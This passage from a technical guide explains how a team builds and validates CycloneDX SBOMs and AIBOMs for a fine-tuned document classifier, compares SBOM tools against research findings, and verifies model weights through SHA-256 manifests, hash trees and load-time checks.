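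Merging can create duplicates, because Syft may already have listed the `.safetensors` files in the image. The schema forbids identical entries in a list, but two descriptions of the same shard will differ in some field, so both will remain. The team should keep its own entry, which has the ancestry and the model card. It should also check the link between the service and the model, because the scanner may have given the service a different `bom-ref`. The merged file would then describe two services, one with packages and one with a model.

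In CycloneDX 1.7, `citations` record who or what supplied particular pieces of information in an SBOM. The team can attribute the package list to Syft and the model card to the engineer who wrote it, so a customer with a question about the card knows whom to ask.

The team could also keep the files separate and connect them with a BOM-Link, an identifier made from an SBOM's serial number and version. This would let several applications that use the same classifier share one description of it. But if the team corrects the model's SBOM and raises its version to `2`, existing links will still point to version `1` and may need updating.

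The team validates the merged file against the published schema. This catches misspelled field names, component types that don't exist and digests of an impossible length. It also catches `sha-256`, because CycloneDX spells the algorithm `SHA-256`.

The schema is permissive in other respects. At the top level, CycloneDX requires only `bomFormat` and `specVersion`, so a file containing just those two fields is valid. A component needs only a type and a name. The schema accepts digests of several lengths but doesn't check that the length matches the algorithm, so a 32-character MD5 value labelled `SHA-256` passes. A dependency on a component that doesn't exist also passes, as does a model card attached to a library, although the written rules reserve the card for models. The team can write a short script to check that every reference resolves and every digest has the right length for its algorithm.

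The last step is to store the SBOM with the release it describes, under the same release number. It should be stored beside the container image, not inside it, because correcting a licence in an embedded SBOM would mean rebuilding the image, which would change its digest. The team should also set the sharing label under `distributionConstraints`. The default, `CLEAR`, places no restriction on who may see the file. An SBOM with details of confidential training data may need `AMBER`, which limits it to people who need to know within the customer's organisation and its clients.

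### Four ways to generate the entries

The team can write the model's entry by hand, which CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to SBOM* lists as one approach. This is reasonable for one model that changes twice a year but not for dozens of models, and people make copying errors. Four kinds of tool can do part of the job, and they differ mainly in where they get their information.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
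|---|---|---|
| Package scanner, such as Syft | Installed packages and some model files | Training data, ancestry and models that load later |
| Extraction from a model hub, with the OWASP AIBOM Generator or ALOHA | What the publisher put on the model's page | Private models, and the application around the model |
| Recording during training, with AIBoMGen | Datasets, model and environment, with digests | Anything that happened before or outside the recorded run |
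| Pipeline logs and a language model, with AIGen | Settings and results from logs, descriptions from code | Facts that neither the logs nor the code contain |

Safronov and colleagues distinguish package scanners that look for traces of libraries in compiled programs, those that read package metadata and container images, and those that inspect source code. Source inspection is the most likely to detect a line that loads a model by name, but that line doesn't show what data the developer trained the model on.

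**Extraction from a hub.** Given the name of a Hugging Face model, the OWASP AIBOM Generator collects the repository's metadata, model card, licence, configuration and links, arranges them as CycloneDX JSON and scores the result out of 100 for completeness (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). ALOHA, a research tool, similarly maps model card metadata to CycloneDX fields. Its developers tested it on 312 models and reported that incomplete metadata and inconsistent cards limited the results.

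Extraction is quick enough to run on a large scale. Erfan and colleagues found 2.9 million models on the hub and generated records for the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. Every record had the required structure, but much of the AI-specific documentation was missing. Such a generator can only rearrange what a publisher wrote, including any mistakes. The classifier's team could use one to draft the entry for its base model, but not for the fine-tuned model, which the team keeps on internal storage.

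*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec that does not rely on what a publisher wrote. The developer trains the model on the AIBoMGen platform, which records the datasets, the model's metadata and the software environment during training. The platform hashes these artefacts and produces a signed AIBOM, along with signed attestations in the in-toto format that describe the steps. Because the model's creator may be dishonest, the platform is designed to act as a neutral observer whose records the creator can't change without detection.

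In the evaluation, the platform reliably detected unauthorised modifications to all the artefacts, and generating the AIBOM added negligible overhead. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed and that overhead is no reason to avoid it. A recorded model may still be unsound, since the platform would also record the digest of a poisoned dataset. The record's neutrality also depends on who runs the platform, so a customer has less reason to trust it if the classifier's own team controls the machines and the signing key.

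When a model starts from someone else's weights, the platform could record which base model the team loaded, but not how the original developer trained it.

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on MLflow, a widely used system for logging training runs. The tool copies settings and test results directly from the logs. Other modules collect metadata from GitHub, Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle, and if one source has no value for a field, the tool tries the next. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, a language model reads the code and documentation and writes a description. The language model can run on the team's own hardware, so proprietary code need not leave the company.

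AIGen writes SPDX 3.0, not CycloneDX. Its validation step logs missing required fields without stopping, so someone has to read the log to find them. The Kaggle module reads headers and metadata but not the raw data files, so it can't compute a dataset's digest.

Pepe and colleagues evaluated AIGen on eight open-source projects, including an X-ray classifier and an air-quality predictor, after adding MLflow logging to the training scripts. They used a small language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and graded each field on a four-point scale. Of the 124 fields AIGen generated, they rated 59% perfect and 32% good, meaning they had only minor omissions. Fields copied from logs were consistently perfect. Most of the problems were in the prose, where the language model sometimes lost context in long files or made things up.

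Those figures probably overstate the tool's performance. The researchers graded their own system, and they had set up the logging themselves, so the logs were in better order than a company's might be. A stronger language model would probably write better summaries, but it couldn't supply a limitation that nobody had written down, and Pepe and colleagues found that the information for this field was often outside the files. An invented limitation is worse than an empty field in an SBOM, since a customer may act on it.

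The classifier's team can combine methods. It can scan the image with Syft, draft the base model's entry with the OWASP generator, and have its training pipeline write out the digests of the shards and the labelled documents as soon as each run ends. A language model could draft the description and limitations if someone who worked on the classifier corrects them. The team should compute digests only from the files themselves, because a language model can produce a plausible 64-character string that doesn't match any file.

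## Check the bill of materials for gaps and errors

The classifier's SBOM now passes validation against the CycloneDX schema, which shows that its fields have the right names and types. It would still pass if the team deleted the tokenizer's entry, gave the wrong version of a package or named the wrong base model. Omitting a component hides any vulnerabilities in it from customers, and listing the wrong version can hide a vulnerability or set off a false alarm.

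The 2026 Minimum Elements leave this problem to suppliers and buyers. The technology news site TechInformed reports that CISA and its partners left confirming an SBOM's "accuracy, coverage, and completeness" out of the baseline. An SBOM with a missing package can still carry a valid signature from its author. Several free tools check whether an SBOM has the expected fields, but Reichmann and colleagues point out that such tools cannot determine whether it lists every relevant component. The team therefore has to compare the SBOM with outside sources, such as the running service, the output of a second scanner and the repository that the model came from.

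### Compare the packages with the running environment

Python's package installer, pip, can list every Python package in an environment with its exact version. The team can run these commands inside the container, or run the first one there and the other two elsewhere:

```bash
pip list --format=freeze | tr 'A-Z_' 'a-z-' | sort > installed.txt
jq -r '.components[] | select((.purl // "") | startswith("pkg:pypi/")) | "\(.name)==\(.version)"' bom.json | tr 'A-Z_' 'a-z-' | sort > listed.txt
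diff installed.txt listed.txt
```

The first command lists the installed packages, and the second extracts the Python packages from the SBOM. Both convert names to lower case and underscores to hyphens, because PyPI treats those spellings as the same name. In the output, lines starting with `<` show packages missing from the SBOM, and lines starting with `>` show packages that the SBOM lists but the container lacks. A package with the wrong version in the SBOM produces one line of each kind.

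Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, made a similar comparison for 200 popular Python projects. They installed each project's dependencies in a fresh environment, recorded the installed packages with pip and tested four SBOM tools against that record. Precision was the share of listed components that pip had installed, and recall was the share of installed components that the tool had listed. If the classifier's container held 80 packages and its SBOM listed 75, of which 72 were installed, precision would be 96% and recall 90%.

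| Tool | Precision | Recall | Versions correct, among components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub's SBOM export | 33.7% | 57.3% | 21.6% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 31.0% |

Even the best tool missed a third of the packages, and more than half of its entries did not match anything installed. The classifier's team should do better with Syft than these figures suggest, because it scans the finished image, where the installer has recorded each package, whereas Bhuiyan and colleagues scanned source code. Some of the low precision may also come from packages that a repository lists for tests or documentation, which a normal installation would skip.

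Many version problems in SBOMs start with the developers. GitHub's SBOMs for Python projects had 9,575 library entries with no version, and for 62% of them the `requirements.txt` file listed the library without a version. A lock file should fix this. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy reproduced all 1,997 dependencies in 65 Python lock files. However, the lock files were also the ground truth, so the test shows only that the tools copied them accurately. A lock file won't list a package that an engineer installs in the container by hand.

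Every JavaScript project in Bhuiyan and colleagues' accuracy test had a lock file, yet Syft found only 40.0% of the packages and Trivy 26.5%, while GitHub's tool found 86.7%. The two studies used different projects and settings, so a team can't assume its own scanner will read a lock file in full.

The pip comparison covers only Python packages. Reichmann and colleagues found that SBOM generators almost entirely miss parts that enter a program during the build or at runtime, such as a library that a compiler copies into an executable. For the classifier, the most important runtime parts are the model's files. The team can log which files the service opens as it starts and processes one document. Each shard, the tokenizer and the configuration file should have an entry in the SBOM, and the team should explain any other model file in the log.

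### Compare the output of two tools

SBOM tools have produced inconsistent results for years. TechInformed describes a 2023 study in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in which researchers ran six generators on 26 open-source Java projects and got different sets of dependencies for the same project. The tools have changed since then, and results for Java are weak evidence about Python.

The tools still disagree in newer tests. Bhuiyan and colleagues ran their four tools on 10,000 repositories in ten languages, and the number of components per project differed significantly between tools in every language except Go. Even in Go, the tools disagreed about versions. GitHub's and Microsoft's tools shared 76.8% of their components, but only 32.6% when the version had to match too. GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's, but a smaller share of them was correct.

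An SBOM can also look complete because it omits data. Every indirect dependency listed in GitHub's SBOMs had a version, but Bhuiyan and colleagues found that when a direct dependency had no version, GitHub's tool left out all the dependencies beneath it.

The formats cause some of the disagreement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) ran Syft, Trivy and cdxgen (a generator from the CycloneDX project) on a fixed set of JavaScript and Rust projects, varying only the lock files available to the tools. It traces the differing results to ambiguities in the SBOM specifications, so two tools can disagree without either having a bug.

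The team should run a second tool on the same image and investigate each component that only one of the tools lists. Agreement between the tools is weaker evidence that the list is complete when both read the same data. In *A Reality Check*, Syft and Trivy gave identical results from the same lock files, so a package missing from a lock file would have been missing from both lists. A second tool is more useful if it gets its data differently. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) classifies cdxgen as a build-time generator, which would make it a good complement to a Syft scan of the finished image.

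### Compare the model entry with its repository

For the base model, the team can check the SBOM against the repository on the hub. It should open the repository at the commit recorded in the purl, not at the latest version. It can then compare the licence, the declared datasets, any parent model and the list of files. For the fine-tuned classifier, the team can check the SBOM against the training logs.

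The team should also read the prose fields, because schema validation accepts any string. When Pepe and colleagues graded the descriptions that a language model had written for their AIBOMs, they needed a separate label for entries that included the model's remarks about its own reasoning.

This comparison can show that the SBOM repeats the publisher's statements correctly, but not that the statements are true. Publishers often provide few statements to compare. In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues published completeness scores for the 97,940 records they generated from Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100, and scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. Licences appeared in 71,640 records (73%) and datasets in 38,542 (39%). Only 16,393 records (17%) had an entry for technical limitations.

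The scores come from the OWASP AIBOM Generator, which sorts fields into five categories with different weights. For each category, the tool divides the number of fields present by the number it looks for and multiplies the result by the weight. It then adds up the five category scores. These are the averages from the study:

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
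| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component fields | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| **Total before penalties** | **100** | | **57.0** |

The tool then deducts a penalty from a record's total of 5% if the record lacks five or more fields that it counts as important, 10% if the record lacks two or three critical fields, and 20% if it lacks four or more. Applying the 5% penalty to the average total gives 57.0 × 0.95, or about 54.2, which is close to the reported mean of 54.31. Nearly all the records therefore seem to have received the 5% penalty.

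The first 20 points are almost automatic because they are for required fields, such as the format's name and the document's serial number, which the generator fills in itself. Most of the variation in scores between models comes from the model card category, whose score had a correlation of 0.888 with the total.

### What the completeness score leaves out

The score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether the value is correct or useful. Nearly every record had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text. Every record had a version, although hub models often lack one, so a customer should check what that value refers to.

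A field can be empty even when the publisher documented the information. None of the records for the 97,940 models had an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or evaluation metrics, but it is hard to believe that no publisher described what their model was for. The generator more likely missed the information or put it somewhere else, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may have affected which fields appear. The 19.51% average for model cards therefore probably understates what publishers have documented.

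Publishers also affect how complete a bill of materials is. Among models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49.04% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7.16% of models with neither. The same generator processed both groups, so its shortcomings can't easily explain the gap.

The score also seems to give no credit for a hash of the weights, and the study's table of fields doesn't include one. The table lists six basic component fields. Five were present in practically every record, and the sixth, the licence, was in 73%. If those were the only fields scored, a record with a licence should have scored about 100% in that category, but none scored above 85.5%, or roughly six-sevenths. The tool apparently checks for a seventh field that no record had. That field may be a hash, in which case all 97,940 records lacked one. Otherwise, a publisher could add a digest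 for every shard without raising the score.

The highest score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, many of them quantized GGUF copies of well-known models. In Liu and Tsai's sample, GGUF repositories never recorded the build environment. A team can use the score to find empty fields in its own AIBOM, but a buyer shouldn't use a minimum score as an acceptance test, because a supplier could pass by filling fields with vague text.

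### Match components to vulnerability advisories

Customers mostly use an SBOM to look for known vulnerabilities, and the lookup depends on a few fields being exactly right. The customer's software sends each package's purl to a database such as OSV, which collects vulnerability reports for open-source software and returns the ones that match. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up `pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3`, they got two vulnerabilities. Without the version number, they got all six ever recorded for the package, and someone would have to work out which ones applied.

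An automated lookup can miss a component that has no purl. GitHub's tool supplied a purl for every component, but Syft did so for only about 60% to 90% of components in most languages, and Trivy for as few as 17.7% in C projects. Before sending its SBOM, the classifier's team should count and fix the package entries that lack a purl or an exact version.

A match means that the product contains a component with a known vulnerability, but the vulnerability may be harmless in that product. Suppose a package in the classifier's container has a flaw in a function for reading images, and the service only reads text. The supplier can say so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which records whether a given vulnerability affects a given product. The customer's software can then close the alert without anyone investigating it. CSAF (the Common Security Advisory Framework) is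 a machine-readable format for security advisories, including advice on how to fix a flaw. The customer can use the SBOM to find the relevant advisories and VEX statements to narrow them down to those that need action.

Vulnerability scanners don't always agree. *A Reality Check* compares two of them on Python dependencies, and Grype reported 148 vulnerabilities where Trivy reported 109. A customer who switches scanners may therefore see new alerts for the same product.

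### Impressive results from a simulated setting

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They built an automated pipeline for trusted research environments, which are secure computing facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. The pipeline lists the installed packages, tracks which libraries and models a program loads, looks up vulnerabilities and links the program's outputs to the AIBOM by hash. Their main results are 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", 96.2% precision in matching vulnerabilities and a 63% cut in human work.

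The 98.7% figure measures how closely the researchers could rebuild a software environment from its AIBOM. They recreated the recorded environments at four sites and compared the components' hashes. The small differences came from operating-system libraries that the original record had missed. Only three of the four sites obtained a bit-identical copy of the whole container. Rebuilding an environment also doesn't test whether the AIBOM described the training data correctly.

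Radanliev and colleagues tested their pipeline's vulnerability matching on 17 workflows and compared it with two existing scanners. Recall was 91.4%, so the pipeline missed about one vulnerability in 12. Most misses came from undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers in older containers, the same faults that weaken ordinary SBOMs. If the reference list of vulnerabilities came from the two other scanners, a vulnerability that all three tools overlooked would not count as a miss.

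The pipeline cut human work from 110 to 41 minutes per validation cycle by taking over format checks, dependency comparisons and vulnerability lookups. A person still has to decide which vulnerabilities matter.

The test setting limits all three results. The main trial ran a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated research environment, and the wider evaluation replayed workflows under controlled conditions. The researchers explain that legal and contractual restrictions make it difficult to run experiments across real institutions. They present the results as evidence that the method is portable and leave everyday use to future work. The trial makes it credible that an organisation can rebuild a well-recorded environment, but a buyer shouldn't expect 98.7% from a supplier whose containers and records are less orderly.

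The paper's published template also shows why a team should validate against the official schema. It gives the model the type `ai-model`, which CycloneDX does not define, so the official schema would reject it. The paper's validation script, which requires only that the type be text, would accept it.

### Whether buyers can use the records

Critics of SBOMs doubt that buyers can do much with them. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague said the SBOM controls in the EU law of that name were already obsolete because of the mass use of generative AI. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations that found uncertainty about how to produce and use SBOMs. Radanliev and colleagues favour SBOMs but point to a lack of tools that can take in vulnerability disclosures and act on them.

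According to TechInformed, the 2026 guidance warns that suppliers and customers of cloud services may be overwhelmed if they exchange a new SBOM every time a service changes. The guidance suggests that APIs could capture snapshots from the supplier's build pipeline. If AI tools make code change faster, a month-old SBOM becomes less useful, but that is a stronger reason to generate SBOMs automatically than to abandon them.

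Supporters reply that an SBOM's value lies in automated matching, and that nobody needs to read one from top to bottom. The best-known supporter is Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs. According to an episode of the podcast Tech Transforms with Friedman, an organisation with SBOMs across its products would save thousands of hours a year in cases like Log4Shell. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, describes combining SBOM data with vulnerability databases and security advisories.

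Friedman also rejects the objection that an SBOM gives attackers a road map. He argues that skilled attackers can take software apart without one and that automated attacks don't use SBOMs. A supplier can also share the file privately with its customers.

But Friedman concedes part of the critics' case. He told SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend that people now understand the need for SBOMs "but we also need quality tools". He was speaking in support of NetRise, which sells such tools, but the independent tests support his point. Matching also finds only vulnerabilities that somebody has reported. RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a conversation with Friedman and the founder of Spice Labs, mentions 360,000 Java packages that contain vulnerable code nobody disclosed. Spice Labs sponsored the conversation, so the number needs independent confirmation. If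 it is roughly right, even a perfect SBOM that lists one of those packages would produce no alert.

For ordinary packages, the supporters have the better argument. A buyer with accurate names, versions and purls can find affected products in minutes, and the tests show which fields to check first. The claim that buyers can already rely on this is harder to defend, because the 2026 guidance itself lists validation and matching SBOMs to security advisories among the areas that need further work.

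The case is weaker for models, because vulnerability databases such as OSV cover software packages, and Radanliev and colleagues note that an analysis of software dependencies can't detect poisoned training data. AIBOMs also lack a settled shared format. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman, 2026) proposes a path toward industry consensus and future standards.

A simpler kind of matching is possible now. A customer that learns a base model contains a backdoor could search its own suppliers' AIBOMs for the model's name, much as Nguyen, Le and Babar searched open-source code. This works only if the suppliers named the base model and the search tool reads the `ancestors` field.

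## Hash the model weights and compare the digests

A customer can read in a supplier's AIBOM which base model the supplier claims to have used, but the name doesn't show that the files on the server are the ones the AIBOM lists. To check that, someone has to compute a digest of each file, compare it with a reference digest obtained through a separate channel, and block the model from loading if the two differ. Computing the digests is easier than deciding which files to include, when to check them, and what a mismatch means, since many mismatches are harmless.

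### What an attacker would have to do

A digest protects a file only if nobody can make a different file with the same digest. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, defines two relevant properties. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same digest as a given file. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a digest. The page also covers preimage resistance, which stops someone from working back from a digest to an input, but this matters little here because whoever checks the digest already has the file.

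An intruder who wants to replace one of the classifier's shards with a backdoored one needs a second preimage, meaning a different file that matches the digest the team has already fixed. With SHA-256, finding one by trying files at random would take about 2^256 attempts. Long files make the attack slightly easier, so NIST subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file from the 256-bit security strength. A 3.5 GB shard has about 55 million blocks, which lowers the estimate to roughly 2^230, still far beyond any computer.

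A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can prepare both files itself. It gives the customer a harmless model to test and approve, then ships a backdoored one with the same digest. Any matching pair will do, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried, so a match becomes likely after about 2^128 attempts. A machine that computed 10^21 digests per second would need around 11 billion years. NIST described the same kind of attacker after a 2005 workshop on SHA-1, an older hash function. It found that the main danger arises when one party prepares a message for another to sign. Model weights suit this attack well because nobody would notice a few kilobytes of odd values among 7 billion parameters.

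SHA-1 and the older MD5 do not protect against a dishonest supplier. The cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang reduced the work of finding a SHA-1 collision to about 2^63 operations, and in 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. An ordinary laptop can produce an MD5 collision in seconds. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013 and wants remaining uses phased out by the end of 2030.

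Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on MD5 or SHA-1. An MD5 checksum still catches a damaged download, which is why some model download tools use one, and it would probably also expose a file substituted by an outsider. But SHA-256 is fast enough that a team gains nothing by accepting the weaker function. Some documentation still uses older functions in its examples, so they are worth checking before copying. One example in *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry coalition that develops provenance standards, labels the hash of a model's parameter file `sha1`.

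SHA-256 processes each block of a file in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for collisions stood at 31 steps for 12 years, until Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 37 in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. A few months later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 38 in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, with a complexity of 2^104.3. They also reduced the complexity for 36 steps to 2^58.1, which makes it feasible to find an actual collision on that version. Their method gave no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256 (the title refers to its larger relative, SHA-512). The remaining margin of 26 steps is comfortable, although it shrank more in 2026 than in the previous decade.

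AI may speed this up. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions and has versions that use SHA-256, so a serious break of SHA-256 would be hard to reconcile with the statement. The statement is less reassuring about collisions, because the designers of SLH-DSA avoided relying on collision resistance.

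US agencies had warned of the discoveries three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. They also report that accompanying guidance told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to sign software. Teams still have no reason to stop using SHA-256 for model files. As a precaution, they can also record a SHA3-256 digest for each file, since SHA3-256 has a quite different internal design.

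### List the files, then hash the list

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. List every file that affects the model's behaviour.
2. Hash each file.
3. Write the paths and digests to a manifest, sorted by path.
4. Hash the manifest.
5. Obtain the reference digest of the manifest by a separate route.
6. Compare the two, and refuse to load the model if they differ.

The first step is where teams are most likely to go wrong, because the weights are only part of what determines a model's output.

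| File | What a change to it could do |
|---|---|
| Weight shards | Alter anything the model has learned |
| Index file | Send the library to the wrong shard for a parameter |
| Tokenizer files | Cut text into units that the model did not learn from |
| Configuration file | Swap two label names, so that every invoice comes out as a contract |
| Custom Python code | Run any command with the service's permissions |
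| Adapters | Change the output while the base weights stay the same |

The document classifier has no adapter or custom code, but many models on public hubs do. A model's configuration can point to custom code in a different repository, and the team then has to copy and hash that code as well.

Separate digests for each file are not enough because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users can mix files that are each valid on their own. Someone could combine the weights from version 1.5.0 of the classifier with the tokenizer from version 1.4.0, and every file would match a digest the team had published. A manifest prevents this by tying the files of one release together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a format built on the same idea, in which one list holds the digests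 of the weights, configuration files, tokenizers and even datasets.

On Linux, the team can create the manifest with standard tools:

```bash
cd classifier-1.5.0
find -L . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > ../manifest.txt
sha256sum ../manifest.txt
```

The second line finds every file, sorts the paths and writes a digest beside each. `LC_ALL=C` fixes the sorting rules, because servers with different language settings may otherwise sort the same names differently and produce different manifests. The `-L` option makes `find` follow symbolic links. Without it, the command would skip the files in Hugging Face's local cache, where each entry in a model's folder is usually a link to a file stored elsewhere. The last line prints a single digest for the whole model.

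The server repeats the work before it starts the service. `APPROVED` holds the reference digest:

```bash
cd /srv/models/classifier-1.5.0 || exit 1
found=$(find -L . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum | sha256sum | cut -d' ' -f1)
[ "$found" = "$APPROVED" ] || { echo "Model files do not match" >&2; exit 1; }
exec python3 /srv/app/serve.py
```

The script starts the service only if the digests match. If somebody forgets to set `APPROVED`, the comparison fails and the service stays down, as it should. To find which file caused a mismatch, the team can run `sha256sum --check` with the saved manifest.

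That command shouldn't replace the script, because it checks only the files listed in the manifest and ignores any that someone has added. The Transformers library looks for a single file called `model.safetensors` before it looks for an index of shards, so an intruder who adds a file with that name could get it loaded instead of the team's four shards, which would all still match the manifest.

A missing file also has to count as a mismatch. In a demonstration, Red Hat signs a small language model from IBM and verifies it successfully, then deletes only `config.json` and runs the check again. The second check fails even though the weights are intact.

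The team needs to get the reference digest from a source that an attacker with access to the model files can't change. Its release pipeline could write the digest to a configuration repository that the storage administrators can't edit. A customer could take the digest from the SBOM if the SBOM arrives through a different channel from the model. A digital signature on the manifest identifies who vouches for it.

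### One changed bit, and 14 GB of them to read

SHA-256 scatters the effect of any change across the whole digest. The characters `0` and `1` differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, and these are their digests:

```text
0   5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9
1   6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
```

They agree in four of 64 positions, the average for two random strings of this kind. Flipping one bit in a 3.5 GB shard changes the shard's digest just as much. How much two digests differ therefore doesn't show how much the file changed. Comparing only the first few characters by eye is unsafe, because an attacker can match a short prefix by trial and error.

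Detecting the changed bit requires reading all the data. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes. If "several" means three to five, the CPU hashes about 330 to 560 MB per second and would take 25 to 42 seconds to hash the classifier's 14 GB.

The team can probably hash the weights faster. Spoczynski and Melara have a reason to stress how slow CPUs are, because they propose moving the work to graphics processors (GPUs). *Sentry* (2025), which tests a similar proposal, notes that modern Intel and AMD processors have built-in acceleration for SHA-256. The team can also hash its four shards on four processor cores at once. The disk may then become the bottleneck. A network drive that delivers 100 MB per second needs 140 seconds to supply 14 GB, however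 fast the processor is.

Spoczynski and Melara report that GPU hashing cuts signing time from minutes to seconds, with a latency of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is more than 1 TB per second, about the memory bandwidth they quote for a GPU, so the figure can't include reading the file from disk. Saving half a minute hardly justifies new software for a server that loads a model once a day. They have in mind companies that verify dozens of large model variants every day, which takes hours of processor time.

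### When a hash tree is worth building

If a shard has only a single digest, a program has to read all 3.5 GB to check any part of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a program check a small piece without reading the rest.

To build a hash tree for the classifier, the team divides each shard into chunks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). That gives 3,338 chunks per shard and 13,352 in total, with the last chunk of each shard only partly full. The digest of each chunk becomes a leaf of the tree. The team then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of values, and repeats this until one remains. With 13,352 leaves, this takes 14 levels. The final value, the root, replaces the reference digest.

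To check one chunk, a program needs the root, which it trusts, and one neighbouring digest from each level of the tree, which it doesn't have to trust. It hashes the chunk, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the neighbour at each level up the tree. If the last value equals the root, the chunk is genuine. The 14 neighbours take up 32 bytes each, so the proof is 448 bytes long. A plain list of all 13,352 chunk digests would take up about 427 KB, which a server with plenty of memory could hold instead.

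A tree is most useful when a program reads only part of a model, such as a few layers at a time from remote storage, or needs to check each piece as it reads it. It also helps when small parts of a large model change often. If one chunk changes, the team recomputes the hash of that 1 MiB chunk and the 14 hashes above it instead of rehashing the whole model. Spoczynski and Melara use trees so that they can verify individual layers after an update. A tree doesn't save this work when fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, because nearly every leaf changes.

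The classifier's service reads all 14 GB when it starts, so a manifest with one digest per file is enough. A hash tree would also be easier to get wrong. Both sides would have to use the same chunk size and order, and the program would have to mark leaves and inner values differently before hashing them, or an attacker could pass off a pair of digests as a chunk of data.

### Choose the moments to check

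A match applies to the files as they were when the program read them. The classifier's files pass through several places, so the team has to decide where to check them.

| Moment | What a match rules out | What can still change the files |
|---|---|---|
| At download | A damaged transfer or the wrong version | Anyone who can write to the machine that received them |
| On entry to the internal registry | Changes between download and approval | Anyone who can write to the registry |
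| At deployment | Changes in the registry or on the way to the server | Anyone who can write to the server's disk |
| At load | Changes on the server since deployment | Anyone who acts between the check and the read |

If the team could run only one check on its finished classifier, it should choose the check at load, which comes after every copy and can catch a change made during any of them. For the base model, the check at download matters more, because if nobody notices a swap before fine-tuning, the classifier will be permanently based on the swapped weights.

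Entry to the registry is the natural point for human decisions, because a person can investigate a mismatch there without delaying a live service, and every later check can use the manifest the team approved then. A check at deployment adds less if the weights are checked again at load, but it detects a bad copy before customers are waiting for the server to start.

At the speeds above, a service that starts 50 servers a day would spend only 21 to 35 minutes of processing time a day on hashing. The delay can be a bigger problem, since each new server joins half a minute late and companies tend to add servers when traffic is rising.

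Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the signing library Google also described, proposes that hubs verify a model's signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. Users could then run the check themselves or trust the hub. Relying on the hub saves work, but the hub checks the model before the download, so its check covers none of the moments in the table.

### The gap between checking a file and using it

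Even a check at load can miss a modified shard. The script above hashes the four shards and then starts the service, which opens the same files again. For at least half a minute, someone who can write to the disk could swap a shard that the script has already hashed. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The gap between checking a file and loading it can last longer than it seems. Programs often map a safetensors file into memory instead of copying it, so the operating system reads parts of the file from disk only when the program needs them. If an intruder overwrites part of a shard in place after the check, the service may pick up the change, even after it appears to have finished loading.

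The simplest remedy is to stop the files from changing by giving the deployment tool write access to the model directory and everything else, including the service, read-only access. The team can also have the service read each shard into memory once, then hash that copy and build the model from it. This needs about 3.5 GB of spare memory if the service processes the shards one at a time.

Linux offers a third option, fs-verity, which stores a hash tree for a file and checks each block as a program reads it. The service then only has to confirm that the file's fs-verity digest matches the expected one when it opens the file. This closes the gap for as long as the file is in use, and it is the one case where the classifier's team might want a hash tree.

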